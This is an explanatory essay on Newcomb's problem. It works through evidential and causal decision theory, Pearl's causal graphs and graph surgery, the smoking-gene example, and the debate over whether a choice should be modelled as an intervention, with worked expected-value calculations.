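# Can causal decision theory represent the link between a decision and an earlier prediction of it?

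## Newcomb's problem, causal graphs and graph surgery

Newcomb's problem is a puzzle in decision theory, the study of how an agent ought to choose given her beliefs and values. The agent faces two boxes, a transparent one that holds $1,000 and an opaque one that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. She may take only the opaque box ("one-boxing") or take both ("two-boxing"). Before she arrived, a reliable predictor forecast her choice and put the $1,000,000 in the opaque box only if it predicted that she would one-box. She knows all this. We assume throughout that the predictor is right 99% of the time, whichever choice she makes.

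The physicist William Newcomb devised the puzzle. It reached the philosopher Robert Nozick through a mutual friend at a cocktail party, according to Slate's *Thinking Inside the Boxes* (2002), and Nozick published it in 1969. Gardner's *Reflections on Newcomb's problem*, a 1974 column in Scientific American, carried Nozick's reply to readers who had sent in solutions. Of the first 148 letters, 89 favoured taking the opaque box alone and 37 favoured taking both. Most of the rest said the conditions were impossible or inconsistent.

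The payoffs are these:

| | Predictor forecast one-boxing | Predictor forecast two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Take the opaque box alone | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Two-boxing pays $1,000 more in either column. According to the dominance argument, the agent therefore does better by taking both boxes, since the million is already in the box or it isn't. The rival argument is based on the predictor's record. People who take one box almost always find the million and people who take both almost never do, so an agent who wants to be rich should take one.

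In Nozick's version, the agent cannot influence the prediction. The predictor makes the forecast and fills the box or leaves it empty before the agent chooses. Spohn (2012), in *Reversing 30 years of discussion*, observes that the case for two-boxing needs only the premise that the prediction does not depend causally on the choice, and that putting the prediction first makes this premise vivid. Not everyone uses the name this way. In *Newcomb's Problem, edited by Arif Ahmed*, a review of a collection of essays, Gallow points out that James Joyce defines the problem so as to exclude backward causation, while Huw Price and Yang Liu argue that the agent should regard her choice as a cause of the prediction. What follows uses Nozick's sense.

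### Two formulas for expected value

B stands for the boxing choice, P for the prediction, M for the money the agent receives and Pr for probability. For simplicity, let each extra dollar be worth as much to the agent as the last.

Evidential decision theory (EDT) ranks acts by the expected value of their outcomes conditional on the act:

V(b) = Σ m · Pr(M = m | B = b)

The sum runs over the possible amounts of money m. Causal decision theory (CDT) ranks acts by what they can be expected to cause. In the version that uses causal graphs, the formula differs in one place:

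U(b) = Σ m · Pr(M = m | do(B = b))

The expression do(B = b) stands for an intervention, in which something outside the modelled system sets B to b, so that the usual causes of B no longer determine it. Pr(M = m | B = b) is the probability that the agent receives m, given the information that the agent chose b. Pr(M = m | do(B = b)) is the probability that the agent receives m if an intervention makes b the choice. Formally, the whole dispute about Newcomb's problem depends on the difference between these two probabilities.

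With the 99% predictor, EDT gives

- one-boxing: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000
- two-boxing: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

This result holds even if the predictor is only slightly better than chance. Many of the readers who wrote to Gardner worked out that one-boxing has the higher conditional expectation when the predictor is right more than 50.05% of the time.

Let q be the agent's probability that the predictor forecast one-boxing. If her choice has no influence on the prediction, q is the same under do(one-box) and do(two-box). Under CDT, one-boxing is then worth $1,000,000 × q, and two-boxing is worth $1,000 more. If q is 0.5, for example, the expected values are $500,000 and $501,000. Changing q changes both values equally, so the $1,000 difference remains, which is the dominance argument restated in terms of expected value.

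CDT is older than its formulation in terms of do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* traces several versions, among them one that David Lewis published in 1981. Lewis worked with dependency hypotheses: complete hypotheses about how outcomes depend causally on the available acts. The agent assigns each hypothesis K a probability, without conditioning on the act, and averages:

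U(b) = Σ Pr(K) · u(K and b)

Here u(K and b) is the value of doing b if K is true. In Newcomb's problem, K can be either of two hypotheses. With probability q, the opaque box contains the million, so one-boxing pays $1,000,000 and two-boxing pays $1,001,000. With probability 1 − q, it is empty, so one-boxing pays nothing and two-boxing pays $1,000. Lewis's formula therefore gives the same figures as the formula with do. The same entry describes the difference between causal decision theory and EDT as one between efficacy (producing a good outcome) and auspiciousness (receiving a sign of one).

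### Causal graphs

The formula with do has a definite meaning only given a causal model, which is usually a graph. Each node is a variable, something that can take different values, such as whether it rained or which boxes the agent took. An arrow from X to Y means that X is a direct cause of Y, meaning that X affects Y by a route that passes through no other variable in the graph. Whether a cause is direct therefore depends on which variables the graph includes, and adding an intermediate variable can make a direct cause indirect. The parents of Y are the variables with arrows into Y, and its descendants are the variables reachable from Y by following arrows forwards. A variable with no parents is exogenous. Unless stated otherwise, the graph has no loops, so no variable is its own descendant.

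Judea Pearl, the computer scientist who introduced the do notation, draws arrows according to which variable is "responding" to which (Pearl 2019, *Causality*). A rule determines each variable's value from the values of its parents and an unobserved disturbance. Smoke responds to fire, so the arrow runs from fire to smoke. Putting out the fire will stop the smoke, but clearing the smoke won't put out the fire.

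The link between the graph and the probabilities is the causal Markov condition. Given the values of its parents, each variable is independent of every other variable that is not one of its descendants. Once the parents' values are known, in other words, news about anything else that does not lie downstream of the variable leaves its probability unchanged. It follows that the joint probability of all the variables breaks up into a product with one factor per variable:

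Pr(x₁, …, xₙ) = Π Pr(xᵢ | parents of Xᵢ)

This is the factorisation of the joint distribution. The graph and each variable's probabilities given its parents are enough to specify the whole model.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) reports a theorem of Pearl and Thomas Verma that the Markov condition holds whenever the graph has no loops and the disturbances are independent of one another. It can fail otherwise, for example when an omitted common cause makes the disturbances correlated. It can also fail for some pairs of quantum measurements, whose results are correlated in a way that no local common cause can explain, and for variables that overlap in content. For example, X + Y and Y + Z are correlated because they share Y, though neither causes the other.

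A test called d-separation can be used to read off the graph which variables the Markov condition makes independent. The test involves looking at every path between two variables, where a path is any sequence of connected arrows, whichever way they point, and at how the arrows meet at each intermediate variable.

- In a chain, X → Z → Y, information passes until one learns Z. A sprinkler makes the grass wet and wet grass is slippery, but once you know the grass is wet, hearing that the sprinkler was on tells you nothing more about whether it is slippery.
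- In a fork, X ← Z → Y, information again passes until one learns Z. Ice-cream sales and sunscreen sales rise and fall together because of the weather, and on days with the same weather the correlation disappears.
- In a collider, X → Z ← Y, the rule reverses. Information does not pass until one learns Z, or learns something further downstream of Z.

The collider is the least intuitive, and Stern illustrates it in *An Interventionist's Guide to Exotic Choice*. Fiona eats lunch and dinner at restaurants with separate suppliers, so whether her lunch was contaminated has no bearing on whether her dinner was. Then she gets food poisoning. If she now learns that the lunch was fine, she should suspect the dinner. Learning that the common effect occurred has made its two possible causes informative about each other.

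A set of known variables d-separates X from Y if it blocks every path between them, and the Markov condition then implies that X and Y are independent given that set. In Stern's restatement of the condition, two variables in a graph must be independent unless one directly or indirectly causes the other, they share a cause, or they both cause something we have already conditioned on.

The predictor's 99% success rate makes B and P very strongly correlated. If the Markov condition holds for these variables, a graph containing both must account for the correlation in one of those ways, and Nozick's story excludes an arrow from B to P. The story suggests a common cause, because Nozick imagined a predictor who measures the state of people's brains before forecasting. An earlier disposition of the agent, C, could therefore cause both the forecast and the choice.

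The probabilities alone can't determine which candidate graph is correct. In Pearl's two-variable example, an arrow from smoke to fire can reproduce exactly the same joint probabilities as an arrow from fire to smoke, if the conditional probabilities are chosen to match. Adding variables sometimes helps, because a collider implies a distinctive pattern of independence, but a chain and a fork through the same middle variable imply the same pattern. *Causal Inference* (2025), a comparison of the main statistical frameworks, notes that predicting the effects of interventions requires assumptions beyond those needed to analyze associations. One common assumption is that causes come before their effects. If no common causes are left out and some technical conditions hold, this assumption is enough to recover a unique graph from the probabilities. Anyone who draws an arrow from a choice back to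 an earlier prediction has to give up or reinterpret it.

### Graph surgery and the truncated factorisation

Graph surgery defines the do operator. To represent do(X = x), we delete every arrow into X, set X to x, and leave the rest of the graph unchanged. In terms of the rules that determine each variable's value, we replace the rule for X with "X = x" and keep all the others.

The corresponding change to the probabilities is equally simple. Drop the factor for X from the product, and set X to x wherever it appears in the factors that remain:

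Pr(all other variables | do(X = x)) = Π Pr(xᵢ | parents of Xᵢ), for every variable except X

This is the truncated factorisation. Conditioning on X = x starts from the same joint distribution but keeps the factor for X and rescales what is left, so it can change the probabilities of X's causes. Surgery removes the arrows into X, so only the probabilities of X's descendants can change.

Pearl illustrates the contrast with a garden sprinkler that someone runs more in dry seasons. If you see that the sprinkler is on, you can infer that the season is probably dry and that it probably hasn't rained. If you turn it on yourself, you can infer neither, because you have replaced the season as the cause of the sprinkler's being on.

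The cut graph is itself a causal model, which affects what the operation can represent about a predicted choice. Huber notes in *Intervening is Imaging is Conditioning* that if the original probabilities satisfy the Markov condition for the original graph, the probabilities after the intervention satisfy it for the cut graph. A variable that has lost all its parents in the cut must therefore be independent of everything that is not downstream of it, however strong the correlation was beforehand.

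The phrase "leave the rest of the graph as it was" also contains an assumption about the world. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an intervention as overriding the usual causes of one variable without interfering with the processes that govern the others. A randomised drug trial is designed to do this. Income and education normally affect who takes a drug, but in the trial a coin toss determines who takes it, and the drug acts on the body as before. The mathematics of surgery does not settle whether an ordinary human choice resembles the coin toss.

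### The smoking gene

The standard illustration comes from a world in which smoking is harmless. A gene causes people to want to smoke, and the same gene causes lung cancer. Stern calls the case "Big Tobacco's Dream", because the gene accounts for the whole correlation between smoking and cancer. The graph is a fork, with G for the gene, S for smoking and L for lung cancer:

S ← G → L

Suppose half the population carries the gene. Carriers smoke with probability 0.8 and non-carriers with probability 0.2. Whether or not they smoke, carriers get cancer with probability 0.5 and non-carriers with probability 0.1.

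Take 1,000 people. Of the 500 carriers, 400 smoke; of the 500 non-carriers, 100 do. Among the 500 smokers, then, one expects 200 cancers in the carriers and 10 in the others, a rate of 0.42. The 500 non-smokers comprise 100 carriers, with 50 cancers, and 400 non-carriers, with 40, a rate of 0.18. These are the conditional probabilities:

- Pr(L | S = smoke) = 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.42
- Pr(L | S = abstain) = 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.18

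The weights 0.8 and 0.2 in the first line are the probabilities that a smoker does and does not carry the gene. Conditioning on smoking raises the probability of the gene from 0.5 to 0.8, because the behaviour is evidence of its cause.

Surgery deletes the arrow from G to S. The factorisation Pr(G) · Pr(S | G) · Pr(L | G) loses its middle term, and the gene keeps its original probability of one half:

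- Pr(L | do(S = smoke)) = 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.30
- Pr(L | do(S = abstain)) = 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.30

300 of the 1,000 people would get cancer whether some outside power made them all smoke or made them all abstain.

A recommendation depends on values as well as risks. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a case with the same structure, in which a potassium deficiency causes both a taste for bananas and migraines, and assigns 1 to the pleasure and −20 to the illness. With those values applied to smoking, EDT gives smoking an expected utility of 1 − 20 × 0.42 = −7.4 and abstaining −3.6, so it recommends abstaining. CDT gives them −5 and −6, so it recommends smoking, and the difference of 1 is the value of the pleasure.

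Most people who meet the case side with CDT, and Nozick used a similar one in Gardner's column to make the point. A man does not know which of two men is his father. One of them died young of an inherited disease, and the gene for it also makes people more inclined to scholarship. The son would prefer an academic career but plays professional baseball instead, because he reasons that a ballplayer is less likely to have the gene. Nozick called this reasoning "perfectly wild". The son's choice may reasonably change his estimate of who his father is, but it has no effect on who his father is.

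The EDT figures give the agent's own risk only if she knows nothing about herself that accounts for the link between gene and behaviour. Suppose the gene affects smoking only by producing a craving, and she can feel whether she has it. The craving then screens off the gene from the act, as weather screens off ice cream from sunscreen, and lighting a cigarette gives her no further evidence about her lungs. This is why the banana case includes the stipulation that the eater has no introspective access to her deficiency and notices no craving. Defenders of EDT have used this point to argue that the two theories agree in realistic cases.

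It is unclear how much of this carries over to Newcomb's problem. Nozick favoured applying dominance there, but warned in the same column against deciding a hard case merely by comparing it with a clear one, since whatever makes one hard and the other clear might also be a reason to decide them differently. At least one difference is that the gene does not depend on how anyone reasons about smoking, whereas the predictor forecasts the agent's decision, including any decision she reaches by thinking about causal graphs. Randomising by coin toss, which makes a drug trial work, would not help her either, because in Nozick's version a predictor who foresees a random choice leaves the opaque box empty.

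*Decision theory*, a LessWrong forum post about Pearl's method, notes that surgery yields definite answers once someone has chosen the variable to cut, but that the method does not make that choice. One could cut at the act, at the inner workings that produce it, or at the output of the computation that the agent carries out. In Newcomb's problem, cutting at the act favours taking both boxes, while either of the other cuts favours taking one. Conditioning on the choice, without cutting, also favours taking one. This leaves open which of these operations, on which graph, fits a choice that somebody has already predicted.

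## What the standard graph represents and what surgery removes

A causal graph of Newcomb's problem might be unable to represent the dependence between the choice B and the prediction P, or it might represent that dependence but CDT might leave it out when ranking the acts. These two objections are easy to confuse because people draw the graph in two different ways, and CDT recommends taking both boxes on either one.

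### The bare graph

The smallest graph has three variables, with the money M depending on the choice and the prediction:

B → M ← P

This graph reproduces the payoff table exactly. It also respects Nozick's stipulation, since no arrow runs from B to P. But the only path between B and P runs through the collider M, which the agent has not learned when she chooses, so d-separation makes B and P independent. The factorisation gives the same result:

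Pr(B, P, M) = Pr(B) · Pr(P) · Pr(M | B, P)

Summing over M leaves Pr(B) · Pr(P), the joint distribution of two unrelated variables.

If a predictor is right 99% of the time whichever choice the agent makes, then Pr(P = one-box | B = one-box) is 0.99 and Pr(P = one-box | B = two-box) is 0.01. Independence requires these two probabilities to be equal, so no values for the three factors can describe this predictor. Forecasts that are independent of the choices could still match them most of the time if nearly everyone chose the same way. Suppose the agent one-boxes with probability 0.995 and the predictor independently forecasts one-boxing with probability 0.995. The forecast is then right about 99% of the time overall, but only 0.5% of the time when the agent takes both boxes.

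On the bare graph, EDT also recommends two-boxing. Conditioning on B does not change the probability of P, so two-boxing has an expected payoff $1,000 higher under both theories, and the puzzle disappears. If the case for two-boxing depended on this graph, one could dismiss it as the solution to a different problem.

### The common-cause graph

Adding the agent's earlier disposition C repairs the omission. C causes both the choice and the prediction, and these two cause the payoff:

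C → B, C → P, B → M, P → M

*Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) uses a graph of this kind for CDT, though it defends a rival theory. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) explains why the extra variable is needed. It allows every arrow to represent a cause, whereas a graph without it can record the correlation only with a non-causal arrow between decision and prediction.

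B and P now have a second path between them, the fork B ← C → P, which carries information as long as C is unknown. To put numbers on it, let C be one-boxing or two-boxing with probability 0.5 each, let B follow C exactly, and let P match C with probability 0.99. Four combinations have positive probability:

| Disposition and choice | Prediction | Probability | Money |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-box | One-box | 0.495 | $1,000,000 |
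| One-box | Two-box | 0.005 | $0 |
| Two-box | One-box | 0.005 | $1,001,000 |
| Two-box | Two-box | 0.495 | $1,000 |

The prediction matches the choice in 99% of cases among both one-boxers and two-boxers. An ordinary causal graph, with no loops and no arrows pointing back in time, can therefore represent the dependence between prediction and choice.

Conditioning on B uses the link between the decision and the prediction. Learning that B is one-boxing raises the probability of a one-boxing disposition from 0.5 to 1, which raises the probability that the predictor forecast one-boxing from 0.5 to 0.99. Learning that B is two-boxing lowers the probability of that forecast to 0.01. The expected values are $990,000 for one-boxing and $11,000 for two-boxing, the same as EDT gave before.

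The predictor could be far worse and conditioning would still favour one-boxing. Let r be the predictor's accuracy, the same for both choices:

- V(one-box) = 1,000,000r
- V(two-box) = 1,001,000(1 − r) + 1,000r = 1,001,000 − 1,000,000r

One-boxing comes out ahead when 2,000,000r > 1,001,000, or r > 0.5005, which is the 50.05% that Gardner's readers found. Lewis gives a condition in *Why Ain'cha Rich?* (1981) that also covers predictors who are better at spotting one kind of agent than the other. The million must be more probable given one-boxing than given two-boxing by more than 0.001, the ratio of the smaller prize to the larger. With the 99% predictor, the difference is 0.98. The predictor therefore needs very little foresight, and Lewis remarks in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem* (1979) that even a poor replica of the agent may have some significant power to predict what she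 does.

The evidential figures do not depend on the prior probability of C, provided it is neither 0 nor 1, because in this model the choice completely reveals the disposition. An agent who is already certain that she will two-box gives one-boxing a probability of zero, and conditioning on an event of probability zero is undefined. Yudkowsky and Soares count this against EDT, since such an agent can evaluate only the act she already expects to perform. Surgery avoids this problem because the intervention sets the value of B.

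### Surgery on the choice

Surgery on B deletes the arrow from C to B and drops the factor Pr(B | C):

Pr(C, P, M | do(B = b)) = Pr(C) · Pr(P | C) · Pr(M | b, P)

Only that factor linked the choice to the disposition. P is not downstream of B, so its probability is now the same for both acts: 0.5 × 0.99 + 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.5. One-boxing is worth $500,000 and two-boxing $501,000, as in the earlier CDT calculation for even odds on the prediction.

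Surgery lowers the chance that the prediction matches the choice from 0.99 to 0.5. The predictor still reads dispositions as well as before, since Pr(P | C) is unchanged, but the choice no longer depends on the disposition. Under do(one-box), the probability that an agent is disposed to two-box but takes one box is 0.5, whereas it was zero in the original model.

It may help to picture 1,000 agents. The predictor has filled 500 of their opaque boxes, 495 of them for the 500 agents disposed to one-box and 5 for the rest. Left alone, the one-boxers average $990,000 and the two-boxers $11,000. If some outside power now made all 1,000 take one box, they would average $500,000, and if it made them all take both they would average $501,000. These last two figures are the ones that CDT compares. MacDermott and colleagues point out that an experimenter could in principle estimate them with a randomised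 trial, assigning choices to similar agents, but only if the predictor could not foresee the assignments. (Whether the agent's own decision is enough like such an assignment is a dispute in its own right.)

The prior of 0.5 makes no difference to the ranking. Let c be the agent's probability that she has a one-boxing disposition. After surgery, the probability that the predictor forecast one-boxing is

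q = 0.99c + 0.01(1 − c) = 0.01 + 0.98c

As before, two-boxing is worth $1,000 more at every value of q, and so at every value of c:

| c | q | U(one-box) | U(two-box) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | $990,000 | $991,000 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | $500,000 | $501,000 |
| 0.1 | 0.108 | $108,000 | $109,000 |
| 0 | 0.01 | $10,000 | $11,000 |

No prior over the predictions can restore the lost accuracy. If q is the prior probability that the predictor predicted one-boxing, the prediction matches the choice with probability q under do(one-box) and 1 − q under do(two-box). These probabilities always add up to 1, but they would have to add up to 1.98 for a predictor who is right 99% of the time about either choice. Some critics conclude that the graph should have had an arrow from the choice to the prediction.

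The same constant advantage appears in cases without a predictor. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) considers two identical deterministic agents who must each cooperate or defect without communicating. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets nothing. Surgery on one agent's act leaves the other's probability of cooperating at some fixed p. Cooperating is then worth 2p and defecting 3p + (1 − p), or 2p + 1. Defecting is better by 1 for every p, even though the two agents are certain to do the same thing. Soares and Fallenstein regard this as a defect in CDT, because surgery accounts for causal connections but not logical ones.

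### The same verdict without graphs

One might suspect that the trouble lies in Pearl's formalism. But CDT recommended two-boxing before anyone stated it with graphs. In a letter of 1972, published as Stalnaker (1980), *Letter to David Lewis*, the philosopher Robert Stalnaker proposed replacing the conditional probabilities in expected utility with the probabilities of counterfactuals. Allan Gibbard and William Harper developed the idea in 1978. In the notation used here, their formula is

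U(b) = Σ m · Pr(b □→ m)

where b □→ m means "if the agent were to do b, she would receive m". The agent would receive $1,000,000 by one-boxing if and only if the million is already in the box. With even odds on the prediction, that counterfactual has probability 0.5. So does "if she were to take both boxes, she would receive $1,001,000". The formula therefore gives $500,000 and $501,000 again.

The counterfactual formula's verdict depends on how one reads "if she were to". In ordinary English, people sometimes reason from a supposed event back to what must have preceded it. *Two-boxing is irrational* gives the example of someone obsessive about getting eight hours' sleep, who went to bed at midnight and got up at eight. Such a person can truly say, "If I had got up at six, I would have gone to bed at ten." Read in this backtracking way, "if I were to take one box, the predictor would have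 foreseen it" is very probably true, and the formula favours one-boxing. The same paper accepts that Gibbard and Harper can simply stipulate the other reading. Lewis does so explicitly, saying that only counterfactuals of the normal, non-backtracking kind persuade two-boxers. Arbital's *Causal decision theories* gives a version in which one imagines the universe as it will be at the moment of acting, changes only the physical act, and runs the laws of physics forwards. The stipulation has the same effect as the missing arrow from B to P in the graph.

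Brian Skyrms's version of CDT avoids counterfactuals altogether. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets it out, Skyrms separates the factors that the agent cannot influence from those that she can. Writing k for a full specification of the factors outside her influence, her expected utility is

U(b) = Σ Pr(k) · [Σ m · Pr(m | k and b)]

The inner sum is the expected payoff of b if k holds, and the outer sum averages over k. Lewis's formula with dependency hypotheses has the same outer sum. In Newcomb's problem it is enough to let k be the prediction, because once the prediction and the act are given, the disposition makes no further difference to the money. Expected value under EDT can take the same form:

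V(b) = Σ Pr(k | b) · [Σ m · Pr(m | k and b)]

CDT and EDT use the same payoffs in the inner sums and differ only in the weights, which are Pr(k) for CDT and Pr(k | b) for EDT. With the numbers used here, CDT gives a forecast of one-boxing a weight of 0.5 for either act, while EDT gives it 0.99 when evaluating one-boxing and 0.01 when evaluating two-boxing. Surgery on B yields the unconditional weights because it does not change the probability of P.

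These formulas can give different values in other problems. Gallow, in *Counterfactual Decision Theory Is Causal Decision Theory*, describes an offer to pay $100 for a bet that returns $1 if a coin lands heads. Suppose there is no fact about how the coin would land if someone took the bet. Then "you would lose $99" and "you would lose $100" are both false and have probability zero, so the Gibbard–Harper formula gives this terrible bet a value of zero, the same as refusing it. Lewis avoided this by building dependency hypotheses out of counterfactuals about the chances of outcomes. The difficulty does not arise in Newcomb's problem, because the contents of the box and the act together determine what the agent receives.

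Any version of CDT that treats the act as causally independent of the prediction will rank two-boxing above one-boxing, so the choice of formalism is not responsible for two-boxing. Yudkowsky and Soares make this point about their own graphs, which matter to the argument only because they represent this independence.

### Why causal decision theorists discard the correlation

Causal decision theorists deliberately drop the link between choice and prediction from their calculation. As Gallow (2020) notes in *The causal decision theorist's guide to managing the news*, according to orthodox CDT an act can tell an agent something about matters outside her control, but she should not take that information into account in deciding what to do. Stalnaker gave the reason in his letter to Lewis. An agent deliberates by comparing what will happen if she does one thing with what would happen if she did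 another. Someone who performs an act because it is a sign of a good state changes the evidence while knowing that the facts stay the same, and "only an ostrich" would count that as a reason.

The letter also explains why the overall correlation between an act and an outcome can mislead. The link between them may have a causal part and a non-causal part, which may reinforce or counteract each other. If they cancel, the act is no evidence about an outcome it does affect, and a rule that used the total correlation would overlook the effect. The common-cause graph contains both a causal path from B to M and a non-causal path from B back through C to P and on to M. Surgery keeps the causal path and cuts the non-causal one.

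Schwarz's lecture notes *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* give a further argument for two-boxing. In the example, a friend has seen inside the opaque box and will signal which choice would be better for the agent. The friend will signal to take both boxes whether the opaque box is empty or full, and the agent knows this without seeing the signal. EDT therefore recommends one-boxing to an agent who knows that anyone with all the facts would advise against it. This is the dominance argument restated as advice. A one-boxer can reply that the friend's signal is the same in every case and so has no connection with the predictor's record.

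One-boxers also argue that if two-boxing were rational, two-boxers would not end up poorer. Lewis answered that two-boxers never had a choice about the million, because there was none in the box when they chose. On this view, the predictor has rewarded irrationality in advance. Schwarz compares this to a game in which people press one of two buttons, marked "blonde" and "dark". Those who press the button matching their own hair colour get a million if they are blonde and a thousand if they are dark-haired. Nearly everyone who presses "blonde" leaves with a million, but a dark-haired person who noticed this would have no reason to press it.

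Lewis did not think this reply should convert anyone. Suppose the predictor instead rewards whichever choice EDT counts as irrational. If that choice were one-boxing, taking one box would be an excellent sign of the million, so EDT would recommend it after all. The same goes for two-boxing. If EDT ranked the two equally, neither would be irrational, so the predictor would never leave the million. Two-boxing would then be $1,000 better, which contradicts the equal ranking, so the case is impossible. A follower of EDT can never foresee that the choice she regards as irrational will earn the large reward, whereas a follower of CDT foresees exactly that in Newcomb's problem. One-boxers may therefore go on treating their wealth as evidence that they chose well, and Lewis called the result a standoff.

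### Foreseeing one's own choice

A prior of 0.5 on C doesn't fit an agent who follows CDT and has done the calculation, because it describes someone who has no idea what she will do. Yudkowsky and Soares observe that anyone who can follow the reasoning, including the agent, can see that it ends in two-boxing, so her probability of one-boxing should be close to zero. Her probability of having a one-boxing disposition should also be close to zero, and she should expect the predictor to have followed the same reasoning and left the box empty.

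This puts her in the bottom row of the table, where one-boxing is worth $10,000 and two-boxing $11,000, the same figure EDT gives for two-boxing. The prediction matches the act she is going to perform with probability 0.99, so she now expects to win what an observer who knew the predictor's record would expect her to win. CDT and EDT now differ only in the value they give to one-boxing, the act she will not perform, which is $10,000 under CDT and $990,000 under EDT. The $501,000 she first computed was never a good forecast of her winnings, though it supported the ranking that is correct under CDT.

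Stalnaker holds that the agent should update her beliefs by ordinary conditioning, which makes full use of the correlation between her choice and the prediction. After taking both boxes, it is rational for her to bet that the million is absent, and with the 99% predictor she should accept odds of up to 99 to 1. If she had taken one box, it would have been rational to bet that the million was there. Stalnaker denies that this gives her a reason for regret, because by choosing differently she could have changed only the fair odds.

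In Newcomb's problem this updating is harmless, because the $1,000 advantage is the same in every row. In other problems with predictors, it can change which option looks best. In one of Schwarz's examples, the agent must take exactly one of three boxes: a red one, a green one and a transparent one that holds £100. If the predictor forecast red, the red box holds £120 and the green box £130. If the forecast was green, red holds £90 and green £70, and if it was transparent, both hold £100. An agent who thinks the three forecasts equally likely values red at about £103 and the others at £100, so she leans towards red. But then she should expect that the predictor forecast red, in which case green is worth £10 more than red. If she leans towards green instead, she should expect a forecast of green, which makes the transparent box the best. Once she settles on the transparent box and expects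 the forecast to match, all three are worth £100.

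## Whether deciding is an intervention or an event to condition on

Graph surgery represents a choice as though something outside the model had made it. Meek and Glymour (1994), in *Conditioning and Intervening*, used this feature to reinterpret the dispute between CDT and EDT. They propose that everyone should maximise conditional expected utility, using EDT's formula. The two camps then differ only over which event to condition on. An evidential decision theorist conditions on the act, while a causal decision theorist conditions on an intervention that brings the act about. Both sides can therefore accept the same principle of rational choice and disagree about "the causal processes at work in the context of decision making".

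Meek and Glymour think that whether the agent in Newcomb's problem should follow CDT or EDT depends on what she believes about how her decision comes about. They don't say which side is right about the problem.

Two-boxers have a reason to welcome Meek and Glymour's proposal. They usually have to admit that they expect to end up poorer than one-boxers, and then explain why that doesn't matter. Stern, in *Correlation, Causation, and Choice*, finds the usual explanations unsatisfying and would like to keep the truism that agents should choose whatever they expect to leave them better off. Two-boxers can keep it on this proposal because, although they do worse than one-boxers on average, an agent who intervenes to take both boxes can expect to do better than an agent who intervenes to take only one.

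### The graph with an intervention variable

To state the proposal exactly, we add a variable I to the common-cause graph:

I → B, C → B, C → P, B → M, P → M

I is exogenous and affects the other variables only through B. Two of its three values, "one-box" and "two-box", fix B regardless of the agent's disposition. The third, "idle", means that no intervention occurs and C determines B as usual.

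Two paths connect I to the prediction. One is I → B ← C → P, which the collider B blocks. The other is I → B → M ← P, which the collider M blocks. As long as the agent has no evidence about anything downstream of I, then, d-separation makes I and P independent. The factorisation gives the same result:

Pr(I, C, B, P, M) = Pr(I) · Pr(C) · Pr(B | I, C) · Pr(P | C) · Pr(M | B, P)

Summing over M and then B removes the factors for those two variables, since each adds up to 1. This leaves Pr(I) · Pr(C) · Pr(P | C), and summing over C gives Pr(I) · Pr(P). The agent therefore learns nothing about the prediction from the value of I.

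With even odds on C, the probability that the predictor forecast one-boxing is 0.5 given either intervention. The conditional expected values are therefore $500,000 for I = one-box and $501,000 for I = two-box, the same as under surgery. If the agent instead conditions on B with I idle, they are again $990,000 for one-boxing and $11,000 for two-boxing. So maximizing conditional expected value recommends two-boxing if her decision is a value of I, and one-boxing if it is a value of B with I idle.

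### Whether the agent is intervening

The independence of I and P helps two-boxers but also creates a problem for them. If the agent's decision is an intervention, the predictor cannot foresee it. But she knows that the predictor reliably foresees the choices of people in her position. In *The Chances of Choices*, Stern (2024) is sympathetic to the interventionist approach but concedes that the agent has no reason to think she is an exception, and so no reason to believe that she is intervening.

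Suppose the predictor reads C perfectly, every wrong forecast comes from an intervention, and interventions produce one-boxing and two-boxing equally often. The predictor then gets half of the interventions right by luck, so a 1% error rate means that 2% of choices are interventions. Someone who knows only this should be 98% confident that she is not intervening.

Stern answers for the two-boxer that a choice is genuine only if it is causally independent of the other factors under consideration, and that the standards of rational choice apply only to genuine choices. On this view, the agent should be confident that her choice isn't genuine, but she should set aside the possibilities in which it isn't and choose for her "intervening self". In the example, that means choosing as if she were certainly among the 2%.

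This is consistent, but it depends heavily on what "genuine" means. In the other 98% of cases the agent also considers the arguments, reaches a conclusion and acts on it. A one-boxer can say that this is all a choice requires, and that an agent deciding how to act should consider the cases she thinks she is probably in. Meek and Glymour's proposal then moves the dispute from the principles of rationality to the nature of choice, where it is not much easier to settle.

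Pearl holds, as a matter of common sense, that agents should always regard themselves as intervening. Stern (2016), in *Counterfactual Reasoning and Practical Reasoning in Causal Graphs*, argues against this with variations on Newcomb's problem. In one, the predictor would be right in every possible case. Nothing could then change the choice without also changing the forecast, so an intervention on the choice is impossible. Stern thinks the agent still has a decision to make, because she doesn't know what the forecast was and her evidence leaves both acts open. In another variation, the predictor errs only when the air pressure fluctuates heavily. The errors then have a cause outside the graph, but that cause is the weather, not the agent's decision. Stern recommends following EDT in both cases.

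An ordinary decision, by contrast, can be an intervention. Moriah wants to paint her skin yellowish for a Halloween zombie costume. Iron deficiency causes both yellowish skin and fatigue, so the two are correlated. But she has good reason to think that her iron levels have nothing to do with her wanting to paint her skin. Relative to that causal system, her decision is an intervention, and she needn't worry that the paint is a sign of fatigue. Whether a decision counts as an intervention thus depends on what produced it and on which variables are in the graph.

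What if the agent is unsure? The obvious suggestion is to average the two calculations. Let w be her confidence that she is intervening, and q her unconditional probability that the predictor forecast one-boxing. With the 99% predictor, two-boxing comes out ahead when

w · (1,000,000q + 1,000) + (1 − w) · 11,000 > w · 1,000,000q + (1 − w) · 990,000

The terms in q cancel, which leaves w > 979/980. Two-boxing is therefore the better option only if she is about 99.9% sure that she is intervening.

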